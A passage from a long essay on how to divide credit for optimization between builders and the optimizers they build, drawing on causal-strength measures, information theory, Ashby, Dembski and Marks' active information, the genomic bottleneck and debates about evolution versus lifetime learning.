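If the logarithm were the correct scale for optimization, some builders and built optimizers would have definite shares. But the correct scale seems to depend on the purpose. In another example from the tutorial, a drug raises the chance of recovery from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure three more people in the first group and five more in the second. Someone with only 100 doses should therefore compare differences in probability rather than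 ratios.

Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, argues for differences on more general grounds. Suppose a teacher sets more homework, and the proportion of students who pass with honors rises from 10% to 30%, while the proportion with an ordinary pass rises from 40% to 50%. (The numbers are mine to invent, but Sprenger uses a similar class.)

Measured by differences in probability, the homework raises the chance of honors by 20 percentage points, of an ordinary pass by 10, and of passing at all by 30. Measured by ratios, it triples the chance of honors but multiplies the chance of passing at all by only 1.6. Sprenger thinks a cause's strength should increase when we widen the effect to include another outcome the cause also promotes. He proves that, given some basic assumptions, only differences in probability behave this way.

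This argument is strong if we want to know what an intervention will achieve. It is weaker for measuring optimization, because hitting a narrower target is supposed to count for more bits. Honors are harder to get by chance than a pass, so a pass should count for fewer bits, but Sprenger's condition rules this out. Sprenger also leaves open whether the argument extends to attributing responsibility for particular events.

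The logarithm is best justified when the process works like a series of filters. If the builder's structure discards seven of every eight settings and the search then narrows what remains by a factor of 128, the two chances multiply because of how the machine works. The logarithm then has a physical basis, as the addition of forces does.

But many builders and built optimizers don't work like this. In the earlier example of the machine settings, structure alone was worth 2 bits, search alone 1 and both together 10. We could still find a scale on which these effects add. If we award 1 point for 1 bit, 2 points for 2 bits and 3 points for 10 bits, the builder gets two thirds of the credit. We could equally award 1, 9 and 10 points, which would give the builder nine tenths. The effects add on both scales, and both keep the results in the same order, so we need an independent reason to choose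 a scale before we can use it to divide the credit.

### What is left to compare

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, offers a reply that doesn't depend on adding. Sober had concluded that different sciences apportion causal responsibility in different ways. Northcott thinks that a single definition covers them all:

efficacy of a cause = effect with the cause − effect with a chosen alternative

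with everything else held as constant as possible. In Northcott's example, a corn plant of an expensive strain grows to 145 cm with the best fertilizer. Without any genes it would not grow at all, and the same is true without any environment that could support it, so genes and environment each have an efficacy of 145 cm. But if the alternatives are the other strains and fertilizers on sale, the choice of fertilizer made an average difference of 45 cm and the choice of strain only 7.5 cm. The first comparison explains why biologists find the causes inseparable, and the second explains why a farmer can still sensibly say that fertilizer mattered more.

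*Comparing apples with oranges* suggests that comparing genes with environment is "trivial rather than meaningless", because each gets full credit once the other is in place.

Northcott's definition can also be a better guide to action than a division of variation. Suppose a farmer gets a yield of 4 from an old greenhouse and an old strain. A new greenhouse would raise it to 6, a new strain would raise it to 8, and both together would lower it to 2. If the farmer can afford only one change, it should be the new strain. But each strain yields 5 on average across the two greenhouses, so an analysis of variance gives the strain no importance and the greenhouse some. No change of scale could make these effects add, because the new greenhouse raises the old strain's yield and lowers the new strain's.

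For a thermostat and its engineer, this approach gives figures like those that came from choosing different baselines: 3 bits for having a thermostat rather than nothing, and 0.07 bits for having this engineer's design rather than the next engineer's. These comparisons are useful, but they aren't shares. Northcott sees no paradox in two causes that each have an efficacy of 145 cm, because their joint efficacy is also 145 cm and nobody needs to add them. Lewontin could accept this and still say that one plant's height can't be divided. With this reply, we can still ask which change would matter more, but not how much of the result belongs to each cause.

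### Systems with no separate optimizer

Another argument is that there is not always a distinct optimizer to receive credit. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* as a whole that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it. For example, a program can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program continues from the new number and still reaches the right answer. A satellite isn't an optimizing system, because if something nudges it into a new orbit, it has no tendency to return to the old one.

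The definition doesn't assume that we can distinguish what does the optimizing from what it works on. Flint describes three ways in which optimizing systems vary. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how far we can separate an engine of optimization from its object. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could make the system optimize for a different target.

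A tree is very robust but has little duality. Flint imagines one growing in a sealed region of soil and air. If we remove some leaves or a branch, it keeps growing toward its full size, and it can grow a new trunk even after being cut off at the base. But no part of the tree does the optimizing while the rest undergoes it.

Flint argues that natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist but doesn't drive this tree's growth, and that no object inside the sealed region corresponds to it. DNA is a better candidate for the engine because it's inside the tree and stays the same as the tree grows. But every cell has its own copy, so damaging a few copies makes little difference, and DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell and the organs that collect water and energy.

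To divide credit for optimization, we need to identify the parts that do it. If Flint is right, a system can optimize without having such parts. Asking which part of such a system deserves the credit is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Flint likewise says that although the liver in Filan's example is necessary for earning money, that doesn't make it the place where the optimization happens.

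The best reply is that some systems do divide cleanly, as Flint acknowledges. A robot that moves a vase to a particular spot can cope with many changes to the vase's position, but a small change to the robot's circuits can stop it completely. A small change to its memory can also make it take the vase somewhere else, whereas no small change to the vase would do this. These are good reasons to call the robot the engine and the vase the object. A thermostat is similar, since turning its dial gives the whole room a new target temperature. Trees are harder to retarget, because giving a tree leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all of its cells.

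This reply shows that credit can sometimes go to the robot rather than the vase. It doesn't show how to divide credit between the robot and the engineer who built it, because the engineer is usually outside the system. We could widen the system to include the engineer. If someone then smashes the robot and the engineer builds another, the vase still reaches its spot, so the engineer has made the system more robust and belongs to its engine. But if the engineer has retired, nobody replaces the robot, and including the engineer makes no difference to what happens next.

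The same test explains why selection seems absent from one tree but present in a forest. Selection does nothing to restore a tree stunted by a mutation, but over many generations it tends to remove the mutation from the forest, so the forest can recover even though the tree can't. So whether the builder takes part in the optimization depends on how long we watch and what we disturb.

Flint's definition also leaves out how a system reached its starting state, which matters for credit. It describes a seed growing into a full-grown tree, but almost no arrangement of the atoms in the sealed region would contain a living seed, so much of what makes the tree improbable was already there at the start. Flint compares optimizing systems to basins in a landscape, and says that people can tip the world into a basin and then let go. This describes well what an engineer does, and it seems wrong to give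 the engineer no credit just because everything afterwards happens without help. So Flint gives a good reason not to expect an engine in every system, but a process that put the system in its starting state may still deserve credit for that.

### Explanations that do not compete

Perhaps the builder and the built optimizer seem to compete for credit only because the question "why did this happen?" is incomplete. A fuller question would state a contrast by asking why this happened *rather than that*. If the builder explains one contrast and the optimizer explains another, each can have full credit for what it explains, and there is nothing to divide.

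The biologist Ernst Mayr drew a distinction of this kind in 1961, using a warbler that left New Hampshire for the south on the night of August 25. Its *proximate* causes were the shortening days, which had prepared the bird to migrate, and a mass of cold air that arrived that night. Its *ultimate* causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve in New Hampshire in winter, and that selection had therefore given them genes that make them respond to such cues. The cold air explains why the bird left that night rather than a week later, and selection explains why warblers fly south at all, while some other birds stay. It would therefore be strange to assign 60% of the departure to the cold air and 40% to selection.

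Dretske's triggering and structuring causes also explain different contrasts. If an electrician wired the thermostat to the heater, the drop in temperature explains why the heater came on at three o'clock rather than four, and the electrician's work explains why the heater came on rather than a lamp.

The thermostat is the arrangement that the electrician structured and the cold triggered, rather than either of these causes. It turns on the heat when the temperature falls. Dretske's scheme therefore gives the electrician and the cold different roles, but it doesn't determine how much credit the thermostat deserves for its part in the outcome.

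### What natural selection explains

It can be hard to say which contrast a builder explains. Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that natural selection explains why a population contains the traits it does, but not why any individual has its traits. In Sober's analogy, a school admits children to a classroom only if they can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room can read that well, rather than only some of them. It doesn't explain why a particular child can, which depends on that child's lessons and abilities.

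If Sober is right, selection and the individual brain hardly compete for credit. Selection explains why most animals alive today have good brains. Genes and development explain why a particular animal has one, and its brain explains why it found food this morning.

The philosopher Karen Neander replied in 1988 that selection not only sorts existing traits but also affects which new ones are likely to arise. Suppose a useful organ requires mutation A and then mutation B, and that B occurs in one birth in a million. If only one animal in a population of a million carries A and it leaves one offspring, the chance that the next generation includes an animal with both is one in a million. If selection has already spread A to the whole population, that chance is about 63%. Selection has made the organ's first appearance over 600,000 times as likely, a gain of about 19 bits, even though it did not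 cause mutation B.

In a 1995 response, Sober still held that this doesn't explain why an individual organism has the organ. Joel Pust later defended a similar conclusion on the grounds that an organism could not have had different parents. If so, without the selection among its ancestors, the animal would never have existed, rather than existing without the organ.

For dividing credit, Neander's point seems more important, because someone asking how a good design came about usually doesn't care whether this particular animal could have had another origin. But Sober's classroom example is still a useful warning about builders that only choose among candidates. If a factory inspector throws away inaccurate thermostats, the inspection explains why all the thermostats in the shop are accurate, but the manufacturing process explains why any one of them is.

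A training run is more like the child's lessons than the admission test, because gradient descent repeatedly changes the parameters of one network. The training run can therefore explain why this policy plays chess well rather than badly. If a developer trains ten policies and releases the best one, that choice is more like the admission test. It explains why the released policy is good, but it doesn't improve any of the ten.

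### When the contrast is the same

Stating which contrast we want to explain resolves some apparent conflicts over credit, but not all of them. For example, the electrician's wiring and the thermostat's switching both help explain why the room is at 20 degrees rather than 10. Neither would have been enough alone, so the effect of each depends on the other.

Bits of optimization always involve a contrast of this kind, between the actual result and the results that were likely by default. A builder and the optimizer it built can both change the chance of a good result, so the same bits could be credited to either. Pointing out that the builder also explains the optimizer's wiring doesn't settle how to divide them. The different-questions argument works best against a vague request for credit, and much less well once someone has specified the target and the default distribution.

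Kevin Laland and colleagues argued in 2011 that Mayr's division between proximate and ultimate causes is misleading when what organisms do changes the selection that later acts on them. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation is a simple example. Learning is a proximate cause of an organism's success, but it also determines which partly correct sets of genes selection can favor. An ultimate explanation of the later genes therefore has to include the learning of earlier organisms, so we can't give selection all the credit for the genes and learning all the credit for what happens within a lifetime.

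## Tracing where the information in a solution came from

Selection and learning can each change what the other does later, so it is hard to assign either a fixed share of the outcome. But we can still ask how the right answer got into the result. For the thermostat, we can ask whether the engineer or the occupant supplied the 3 bits needed to pick the comfortable temperature band out of eight. One proposal is to credit each level with the bits about the right answer that it supplied itself, but not with bits that it only passed along.

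### Why a copy adds nothing

The *mutual information* between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is how much learning Y reduces our uncertainty about X. Let X be the band that the occupant finds comfortable, Y the engineer's specification, and Z the setting of the thermostat that a factory builds from it. If the factory knows nothing about the occupant except what is in the specification, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

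This is the *data-processing inequality*. If all eight bands are equally likely and the engineer asked the occupant, the specification contains 3 bits about X, and so does a thermostat that copies it exactly. If the factory can only make one model for the four colder bands and one for the four warmer ones, the thermostat contains 1 bit, and no later stage can recover the other 2 from the thermostat alone. Recovering them requires consulting the occupant again, for example through a dial.

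Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues defined a measure called intrinsic contribution, which also gives a copying thermostat no credit. It measures uncertainty about the outcome, so it would credit a thermostat that jumped at random between bands. The method in this section would not, because random jumps contain no information about what the occupant wants.

This doesn't get rid of interactions. Suppose the thermostat and the occupant's remote control each store half of a code for the comfortable band, and neither half gives any information alone. Then whichever half we learn second gets credit for all 3 bits.

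Mutual information also doesn't measure the work of drawing conclusions. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position. A program that starts with only the rules and improves by playing against itself receives nothing else from outside except random numbers, so nothing it learns counts as new information about chess. By this measure, all the credit goes to the rules, although someone who has only read them plays badly. According to Evolution News & Views' *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (2012), the biologist Peter Medawar made the general point in the 1980s that a system that only works out the consequences of its axioms produces no new information, since the axioms already imply everything it finds. That's true in Medawar's sense of information, but working out the consequences can be most of the work of finding a solution.

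### Can a chess machine outplay its designer?

In 1952 W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. The obvious objection is that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) compares this to a medieval engineer's argument that no machine could deliver more work than its operator puts in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shoveling coal into a furnace, because this small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. The process conserves energy at each stage.

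Ashby thought that selection could work in the same way. Producing candidate answers is easy, because any random source will eventually produce all of them. He calculated that one trigonometric equation takes about 73 binary symbols to write, and that the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimeter of air would produce that sequence more than a hundred thousand times a second. Rejecting the wrong candidates is difficult, but a designer can build a device to do it without knowing which candidate will survive.

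Ashby had built such a device, the homeostat, which kept changing its own connections until four needles came to rest near the center. It drew on about 300,000 random combinations of settings, and Ashby hadn't worked out in advance which ones would succeed. Picking one combination from that many takes about 18 bits of information.

In chess, the machine could vary its play at random and keep the variations that win. Because the variation is random, only the results contain information about good chess. A game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result supplies at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, and 10,000 games supply at most about 16,000. If the machine plays people other than its designer, these bits don't come from the designer. An editor introducing a reprint of Ashby sums up the 1952 article by saying that the machine's true designer is the explicit designer together with the environment.

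Another of Ashby's examples shows that whoever makes a selection need not be the one who supplies the information for it. Ashby wants a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. Ashby concludes that some amplification has occurred, since his 1-bit selection led to a 15.6-bit one. But the secretary had to get the number from the directory, so if we follow the information, the credit for those 15.6 bits goes to whoever compiled it.

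### Searching for a search

Someone still had to hire the secretary and print the directory. The mathematician William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks have tried to measure what it costs to obtain a good search. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, compare a blind search, which succeeds with probability p, with an assisted search, which succeeds with probability q. The *active information* of the assisted search is

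active information = log₂(q/p)

This is the same formula as the score v that we have been dividing between builders and the optimizers they built. In one of their examples, the target is the bottom-right square of a 4-by-4 grid, so p is 1/16. A searcher knows that one of two search methods applies but not which. One picks at random from the four squares on the right, and the other from the bottom twelve squares. If the two are equally likely, the chance of success is

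q = (1/2 × 1/4) + (1/2 × 1/12) = 1/6

and the active information is log₂(16/6), or 1.41 bits. If the target is in the bottom-left corner instead, q falls to 1/24 and the active information is about −0.6 bits, so the same assistance now does harm.

Dembski and Marks then treat the choice of search as a search of its own. They define a search by the probability it gives to each possible outcome, and consider all such searches. On average, these succeed no more often than blind search, which succeeds with probability p. If a fraction f of them succeed with probability q or more, those alone contribute at least f × q to the average, so f can't be larger than p/q. Picking such a search blindly therefore requires at least log₂(q/p) bits, which equals the active information provided by a search that succeeds with probability q.

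Finding a better search can take much more information than that search saves. By their formula, only 1 in 32,768 of the possible searches of the 4-by-4 grid would find a given square at least half the time. Finding one of these blindly takes 15 bits, but using it saves only 3 bits in the original search.

Evolution News & Views gives a simpler example. Rolling a die finds item 6 with probability 1/6. There are also six machines, each of which delivers a different favored item half the time and each of the other five items a tenth of the time. Picking a machine at random and using it once also finds item 6 with probability 1/6. The machine that favors item 6 contributes 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and the other five together contribute 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/12. The article leaves out the second contribution, a small mistake that leads it to conclude that looking for a machine lowers the chance of finding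 item 6.

Dembski and Marks conclude that a search can't be expected to do better than chance unless active information enters at some level above it, so they credit a good search's success to whatever chose it. The argument belongs to the intelligent design movement, which holds that some features of living things are the work of an intelligence, and which biologists overwhelmingly reject. The 2010 paper lists Dembski as a fellow of the Discovery Institute, the movement's main organization. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, Dembski announced a 2025 monograph that presents the idea as a law of nature comparable to the second law of thermodynamics. Under this proposed law, searches only redistribute existing information. *Conservation of arguments* (2025), a reply by critics to other recent articles by Dembski, describes those articles' case against evolution as a repeat of the active-information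 argument.

Ashby found that a 1-bit choice could direct a 15.6-bit selection, while Dembski and Marks found that choosing a search takes at least as much information as it saves. Both calculations are correct, though they seem contradictory, because they use different sets of alternatives. Ashby chose between two plumbers in a city that already had telephone directories. Dembski and Marks would also count every possible secretary, including those who dial numbers at random.

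### The assumption about which searches are likely

The critics mainly object that this way of counting alternatives doesn't describe the physical world. Häggström made this objection in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* to an earlier version of Dembski's argument, which used the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. These theorems are about algorithms that search for high values of a function, such as the fitness of each possible DNA sequence. All algorithms that never check the same place twice do equally well when averaged over every possible function, so none beats blind search.

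Häggström points out that averaging over every function is the same as assigning each DNA sequence a fitness at random, independently of all the others. This makes the theorem almost obvious. If we shuffle a deck and spread it face down, no method of turning over cards finds the ace of spades faster than any other, because the cards already turned over don't help locate it.

In a world like that, changing one letter of a healthy animal's DNA would be as bad as replacing the entire genome with random letters. In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which is why offspring usually survive their mutations and why small improvements can lead toward larger ones. *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* makes the same point with pictures. If every possible image is equally likely, an image will almost certainly look plain grey, but nobody would expect this of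 a photograph.

Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, raise a similar objection to the later theorem. Most of the searches it counts ignore fitness altogether, and some move toward lower fitness. Suppose an organism has a stretch of DNA 1,000 letters long. Changing one letter can produce 3,000 neighboring sequences. If the organism starts from a random sequence and moves once to its fittest neighbor, it finds the fittest sequence of all whenever it starts there or next to it. Success is then about 3,001 times as likely as with a blind pick, so a single uphill step provides 11.6 bits of active information.

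This holds even if fitness varies at random from one sequence to the next. In English's simulations of this worst case, organisms that climbed until they got stuck typically ended up fitter than 99.98% of all sequences. Real fitness surfaces are much smoother, because in ordinary physics most interactions between distant parts are weak. Climbing is far more effective on smoother surfaces. So a large amount of active information requires only that organisms differ in fitness and that similar causes tend to have similar effects.

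Dembski (2022) replies in *Conservation of Information* that the general version of the theorem doesn't require equal probabilities. That is correct, but the number of bits needed to pick out a good search still depends on an average. If the searches that the world tends to produce succeed with average probability a, then the fraction that succeed with probability at least q can be as large as a/q, so picking one out takes at least log₂(q/a) bits. This minimum is high if most searches are poor, because a is then close to p. But where organisms reproduce and differ in fitness, a can be much larger than p, and picking out a good search may take very few bits.

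### Where the regress would stop

Dembski can still reasonably ask why the world tends to produce good searches. He quotes the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who doesn't support intelligent design, asking where such favorable fitness surfaces come from and answering that no one knows. For nested optimizers, the question leads from the thermostat to the engineer who designed it, to the selection that shaped the engineer's brain, to the environments in which that selection occurred, and to the laws of physics. If each stage has to supply at least as much information as the next, the earliest stage gets all the credit.

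In 2022 Dembski gave two ways that tracing the information back could end. Either it was there from the beginning, or an intelligence put it in. *Irreducible Intelligence*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, lists brute chance as a third. Richard Dawkins had already objected, in a 2000 email that Evolution News & Views reproduces, that design is itself a regress and the biggest import of complexity imaginable. An intelligence that can choose a good search is also improbable, so if everything improbable needs a source, that intelligence needs one too.

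The regress has a more basic problem when it reaches the laws of physics, because scoring them in bits requires knowing how probable they were among all possible laws. Nobody has that probability distribution, and we have only one universe from which to estimate it. Felsenstein and English leave it to cosmologists to ask who or what set these laws, since biologists study what evolution does under them.

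Tracing information back also usually leads to several sources rather than one first chooser. A thermostat with a dial gets some of its bits from the engineer and others from the occupant who sets it, and a chess machine gets some from its designer and others from its opponents. How far back to trace depends on the question, and we can, for instance, take the laws of physics and the existence of engineers as given. But we have to choose that stopping point, just as we had to choose a baseline for the removal test.

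### How fast selection can add information

If we take the environment as given, we can ask how much information natural selection has put into a genome. The physicist David MacKay worked out a simple model of this in a 2003 textbook on information theory. Each organism has G genes, each of which is either right or wrong, and its fitness is the number that are right. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

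Without sex, children differ from their parent only through mutation. Once a genome is well above average, most mutations make it worse, and MacKay found that a population without sex then gains at most about 1 bit per generation. With sex, each child gets a random mixture of two parents' genes, and the gain can be on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the number of bits in the genome.

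Suppose G is a million and each gene is at first as likely to be right as wrong. The number of right genes then varies between organisms with a standard deviation of 500. The fitter half have, on average, about 400 more right genes than the whole population. Mixing the survivors' genes keeps their average and produces new variation, so the next round of selection can raise the average again.

A population can gain hundreds of bits even though each organism's survival or death conveys at most 1 bit, because thousands of organisms produce thousands of such results in each generation, and sex allows the population to combine what different lineages have gained. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a general limit on the rate of this gain. A population can't gain information faster than its size multiplied by the "cost of selection", which depends on how much fitness varies among its members.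 They measure information by comparing the gene frequencies that selection produces with those that mutation and chance alone would produce. This is a removal test with a clearly defined baseline.

They also found that keeping information in the genome requires selection, and that the amount depends on how the information is stored. Holding a single gene firmly in one of its two variants takes much more selection than spreading the same bit across many genes, each under weak selection. A height or body shape that depends on thousands of genes may therefore take less selection to maintain than one indispensable gene.

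### A genome too small to list its brain

A genome's size limits how much information it can hold, however fast selection works. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared this with the number of bits needed to list the connections in a human brain. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the full list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

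The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing those connections would take about 63,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. Evolution could therefore have fixed every connection, and the wiring is in fact much the same from one worm to the next.

The genome can contribute more than one part in 600,000 of what matters in a human brain, because it can specify a simple rule, such as "connect to nearby cells of this type", that development applies billions of times. Many of the remaining details may come from accidents of growth rather than experience, and make no difference to what the brain can do. Zador concluded that animals owe much of their behavior to innate wiring, which the genome has to encode in compressed form because its capacity is limited. He calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*.

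Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador (2024) tested the idea with artificial neural networks. They gave each neuron in a large network a label. A much smaller network, standing in for the genome, took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. They trained the two networks together so that the small one would generate a large one that worked well from the start. They could compress several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the regenerated networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further training. On harder problems, the compressed starting point also made it easier for a network to learn new tasks.

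By the data-processing inequality, the regenerated network can't contain more information about its task than the small network that produced it, even if a thousand numbers generate a million connections. The experiments therefore suggest that most of the bits in an ordinary trained network contribute little to its performance, so counting bits would be a poor way to divide credit.

### Evolution against a lifetime of learning

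The same comparison came up in a 2023 dispute about AI. Some researchers had argued that humans suddenly became far more capable than anything natural selection had prepared them for, and that AI systems might make a similar leap beyond their training. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied that humans made this leap because evolution had built a learner, and learning within a lifetime then did far more optimization than evolution itself. Most of what people learned died with them until they could pass it on through culture. Pope put the learner's optimization power at roughly billions of times that of evolution, and argued that AI developers would have to deliberately create a similar imbalance to get a similar leap.

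Counting updates gives a ratio of that size. A 25-year generation lasts about 800 million seconds, so a brain that adjusts itself a few times a second makes billions of adjustments for each one that selection makes. But this ratio compares only speeds, and selection has continued for hundreds of millions of generations since the first nervous systems, while each brain has one lifetime and starts largely afresh.

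Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that people learn most of what they know during their lives. He estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He compares the genome to a learning system's source code, and a lifetime of experience to the training run. But in his account, the small innate remainder includes the circuits for hunger, pain and social drives, which determine what the rest of the brain learns to pursue. If credit were divided by counting updates, these circuits would get almost none.

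An experiment from the 1930s supports the importance of the innate part. The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua learned to do many things but never to speak, and since her experience was similar to the boy's, the decisive difference was in their genes. Accumulated learning was decisive in another comparison: people who lived 50,000 years ago had nearly the same genes as people today but no writing or mathematics. Both comparisons are removal tests, and in both the missing level gets a large share of the credit.

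How much larger one side's contribution appears depends on whether we count computation or stored information. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines estimated that a human lifetime involves about 10²⁴ operations and all of evolution about 10⁴¹. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from experiments on memory, that an adult retains only about a billion bits. Natural selection preserves the sequence of perhaps a tenth of the human genome, which can hold at most about 600 million bits.

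| What we count | Evolution | One lifetime | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 6 × 10⁹ bits in the genome | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits to list the brain's connections | Lifetime, about 600,000 times |
| Information retained | At most about 6 × 10⁸ bits | About 10⁹ bits | Roughly equal |
| Updates per generation | 1 | Billions | Lifetime, billions of times |
| Computation spent | About 10⁴¹ operations | About 10²⁴ operations | Evolution, 10¹⁷ times |

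All these figures are rough, but better estimates would hardly change the pattern. Pope's argument depends on the row for updates, while someone who wanted to give evolution nearly all the credit could choose the row for computation. Information retained is the closest of the four measures to the proposal we started with, and it doesn't clearly favor either side.

For AI systems, the count can also assign most of the credit to a third party. The program that trains a language model is short, but the training text may run to trillions of words. Most of the information about history or medicine in such a model came from the people who wrote that text, and the training algorithm and the model both just copy it. A policy that learns from success or failure at a task gets at most 1 bit from each attempt, and that bit comes from whatever checks the result.

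Some commenters have asked whether models that reason at length before answering now fit Pope's description of a powerful inner process. One reply was that training can adjust a model in response to the reasoning itself, whereas nothing an animal learns changes its genome. Each new animal also has to start learning from the beginning, while a model keeps its parameters from one problem to the next.

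### One bit can outweigh a million

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favored text that people would rate lowest. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and by the time the researchers woke up, the model wrote nothing else. The correct and incorrect programs differed by only one bit. The ratings, the text and the model's millions of parameters contained far more information, but with the sign reversed, training used all of it to produce the wrong result.

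A large amount of information can also matter very little. Someone who memorized Ashby's telephone directory would learn hundreds of thousands of bits, nearly all of them useless for finding a plumber. In the genomic bottleneck experiments, networks still performed well after losing most of their stored bits.

This limits what we can conclude from estimates for evolution and learning. Even if the genome contributed only a few million bits to human thought, those could include the bits that make a brain able to learn language, as Gua's failure suggests. We could try to correct for this by weighting each bit by how much worse the result would be without it, but that is the removal test again, and the bits interact. For example, the sign of the reward is useless without a model to train, and training a model with the wrong sign makes it worse than useless.

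## Search done in advance and search done on the spot

If credit is assigned by tracing information, working out a chess move that the rules already determine earns none. But something has to search for that move, and under another proposal the credit goes to whichever level did the searching. In the thermostat example, that is the engineer, who compared designs and rejected the bad ones, because the thermostat doesn't compare options. If the occupant wakes up cold, considers a few remedies and stuffs a towel under the door, the credit goes to the occupant's brain, even though natural selection built that brain.

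### Bees, beavers and people

Yudkowsky relies on this contrast in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither worked out how to do it; natural selection did that searching. A beaver can't figure out how to build a hive. Until recently, Yudkowsky writes, animal brains were "pieces but not players" in the history of optimization. People can find new designs within a lifetime, much faster than selection can. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky estimates that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

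Yudkowsky thinks that animal brains, unlike evolution, couldn't produce a wide range of designs or accumulate results. A cat learns throughout its life, but the learning disappears when the cat dies. This explains why cats have changed the world so little, but a cat may still deserve some credit for catching a particular mouse.

One reader objected that brains had long played a part in evolution, because animals choose their mates. If peahens compare peacocks and prefer the most impressive tails, their brains do some of the selecting that shapes the next generation of peacocks. In that case, brains are optimizers that evolution built and that also do part of evolution's search.

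Yudkowsky separates the *object level*, which contains the things that get optimized, from the *meta level*, which is the process that optimizes them. Before humans, the object level contained cats and butterflies, and the meta level contained mutation, recombination and selection. Changes at the object level rarely altered the meta level. The invention of sex was an exception, because it changed how selection worked. Similarly, scientific discoveries make further discoveries easier, but the human brain that makes them has stayed almost the same. Yudkowsky calls a level "protected" if its own products don't rewrite it.

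A protected level is convenient for dividing credit, because we can hold it constant and measure what accumulates below it. But we can't infer the two levels' shares from their complexity. A cat's anatomy is much more complicated than the rules of natural selection, although selection did all the searching that produced it. Skill doesn't carry over between levels either. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that Deep Blue's programmers were not superhuman chess players. They searched for a good chess program, which then searched for good moves.

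### Discounting for earlier optimization

A student who has memorized the answers to an exam can score as well as one who works them out. To distinguish such cases, Yudkowsky suggested judging a system's intelligence by dividing its optimization power by the resources it used. Alternatively, we might ask how much prior optimization it would take to get the same result with the same resources or fewer. The memorized answers would then count for less, because somebody else had already worked them out.

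It's hard to turn this into a formula. Suppose we subtract the bits that went into a thermostat's design from the bits it achieves. If an engineer used 3 bits to choose the temperature band and the thermostat achieves 3 bits each night, its credit after the first night is zero. After a year of independent nights, its credit is 1,095 − 3 = 1,092 bits, so the subtraction makes almost no difference.

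Dividing by resources has problems too. The economist Robin Hanson objected that output is rarely proportional to resources. He recommended a production function, which gives the output for each combination of inputs, so we could see how much the output would rise if one input increased slightly. In a follow-up essay, Yudkowsky agreed that simple division was naive. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, their ratios are equal, but the second is probably the better design. To use a production function, we would still need some way to value the inputs and outputs, many of which, such as a unique essay or a memory, have no common unit.

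A reader raised the harder case of a task to output 10 million binary digits with no two neighboring digits different. Only two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs succeed, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. Producing a pleasant song of the same length scores fewer bits and is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the digit task seems easy only because the reader found the short program without noticing any effort. The task would be practically impossible for a searcher that could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed.

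The difficulty has therefore shifted from doing the task to finding a program that does it. How hard that is depends on who is looking and what they already know. Yudkowsky takes random selection as the base case and says there is no other absolute measure of easiness. A discount for prior optimization needs a baseline for the same reason the removal test does.

### Who gets credit for the Moon landing?

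Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. Yudkowsky considers how much of this difference comes from better individual brains and how much from other advantages, such as a much larger population and much better communication. He begins by treating these as competing shares, so the more we attribute to writing, the less we can attribute to brains. He compares this to an investment portfolio that returned 20%, where a higher return on the stocks implies a lower return on the bonds.

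These causes probably don't add the way portfolio returns do. Yudkowsky imagines the objection that chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. Writing helps only a species that has something worth writing down, so there is a "joint causal dependency". The reply is that no single human brain could have discovered and harnessed electricity either. Both points seem right, and together they describe an interaction between the causes.

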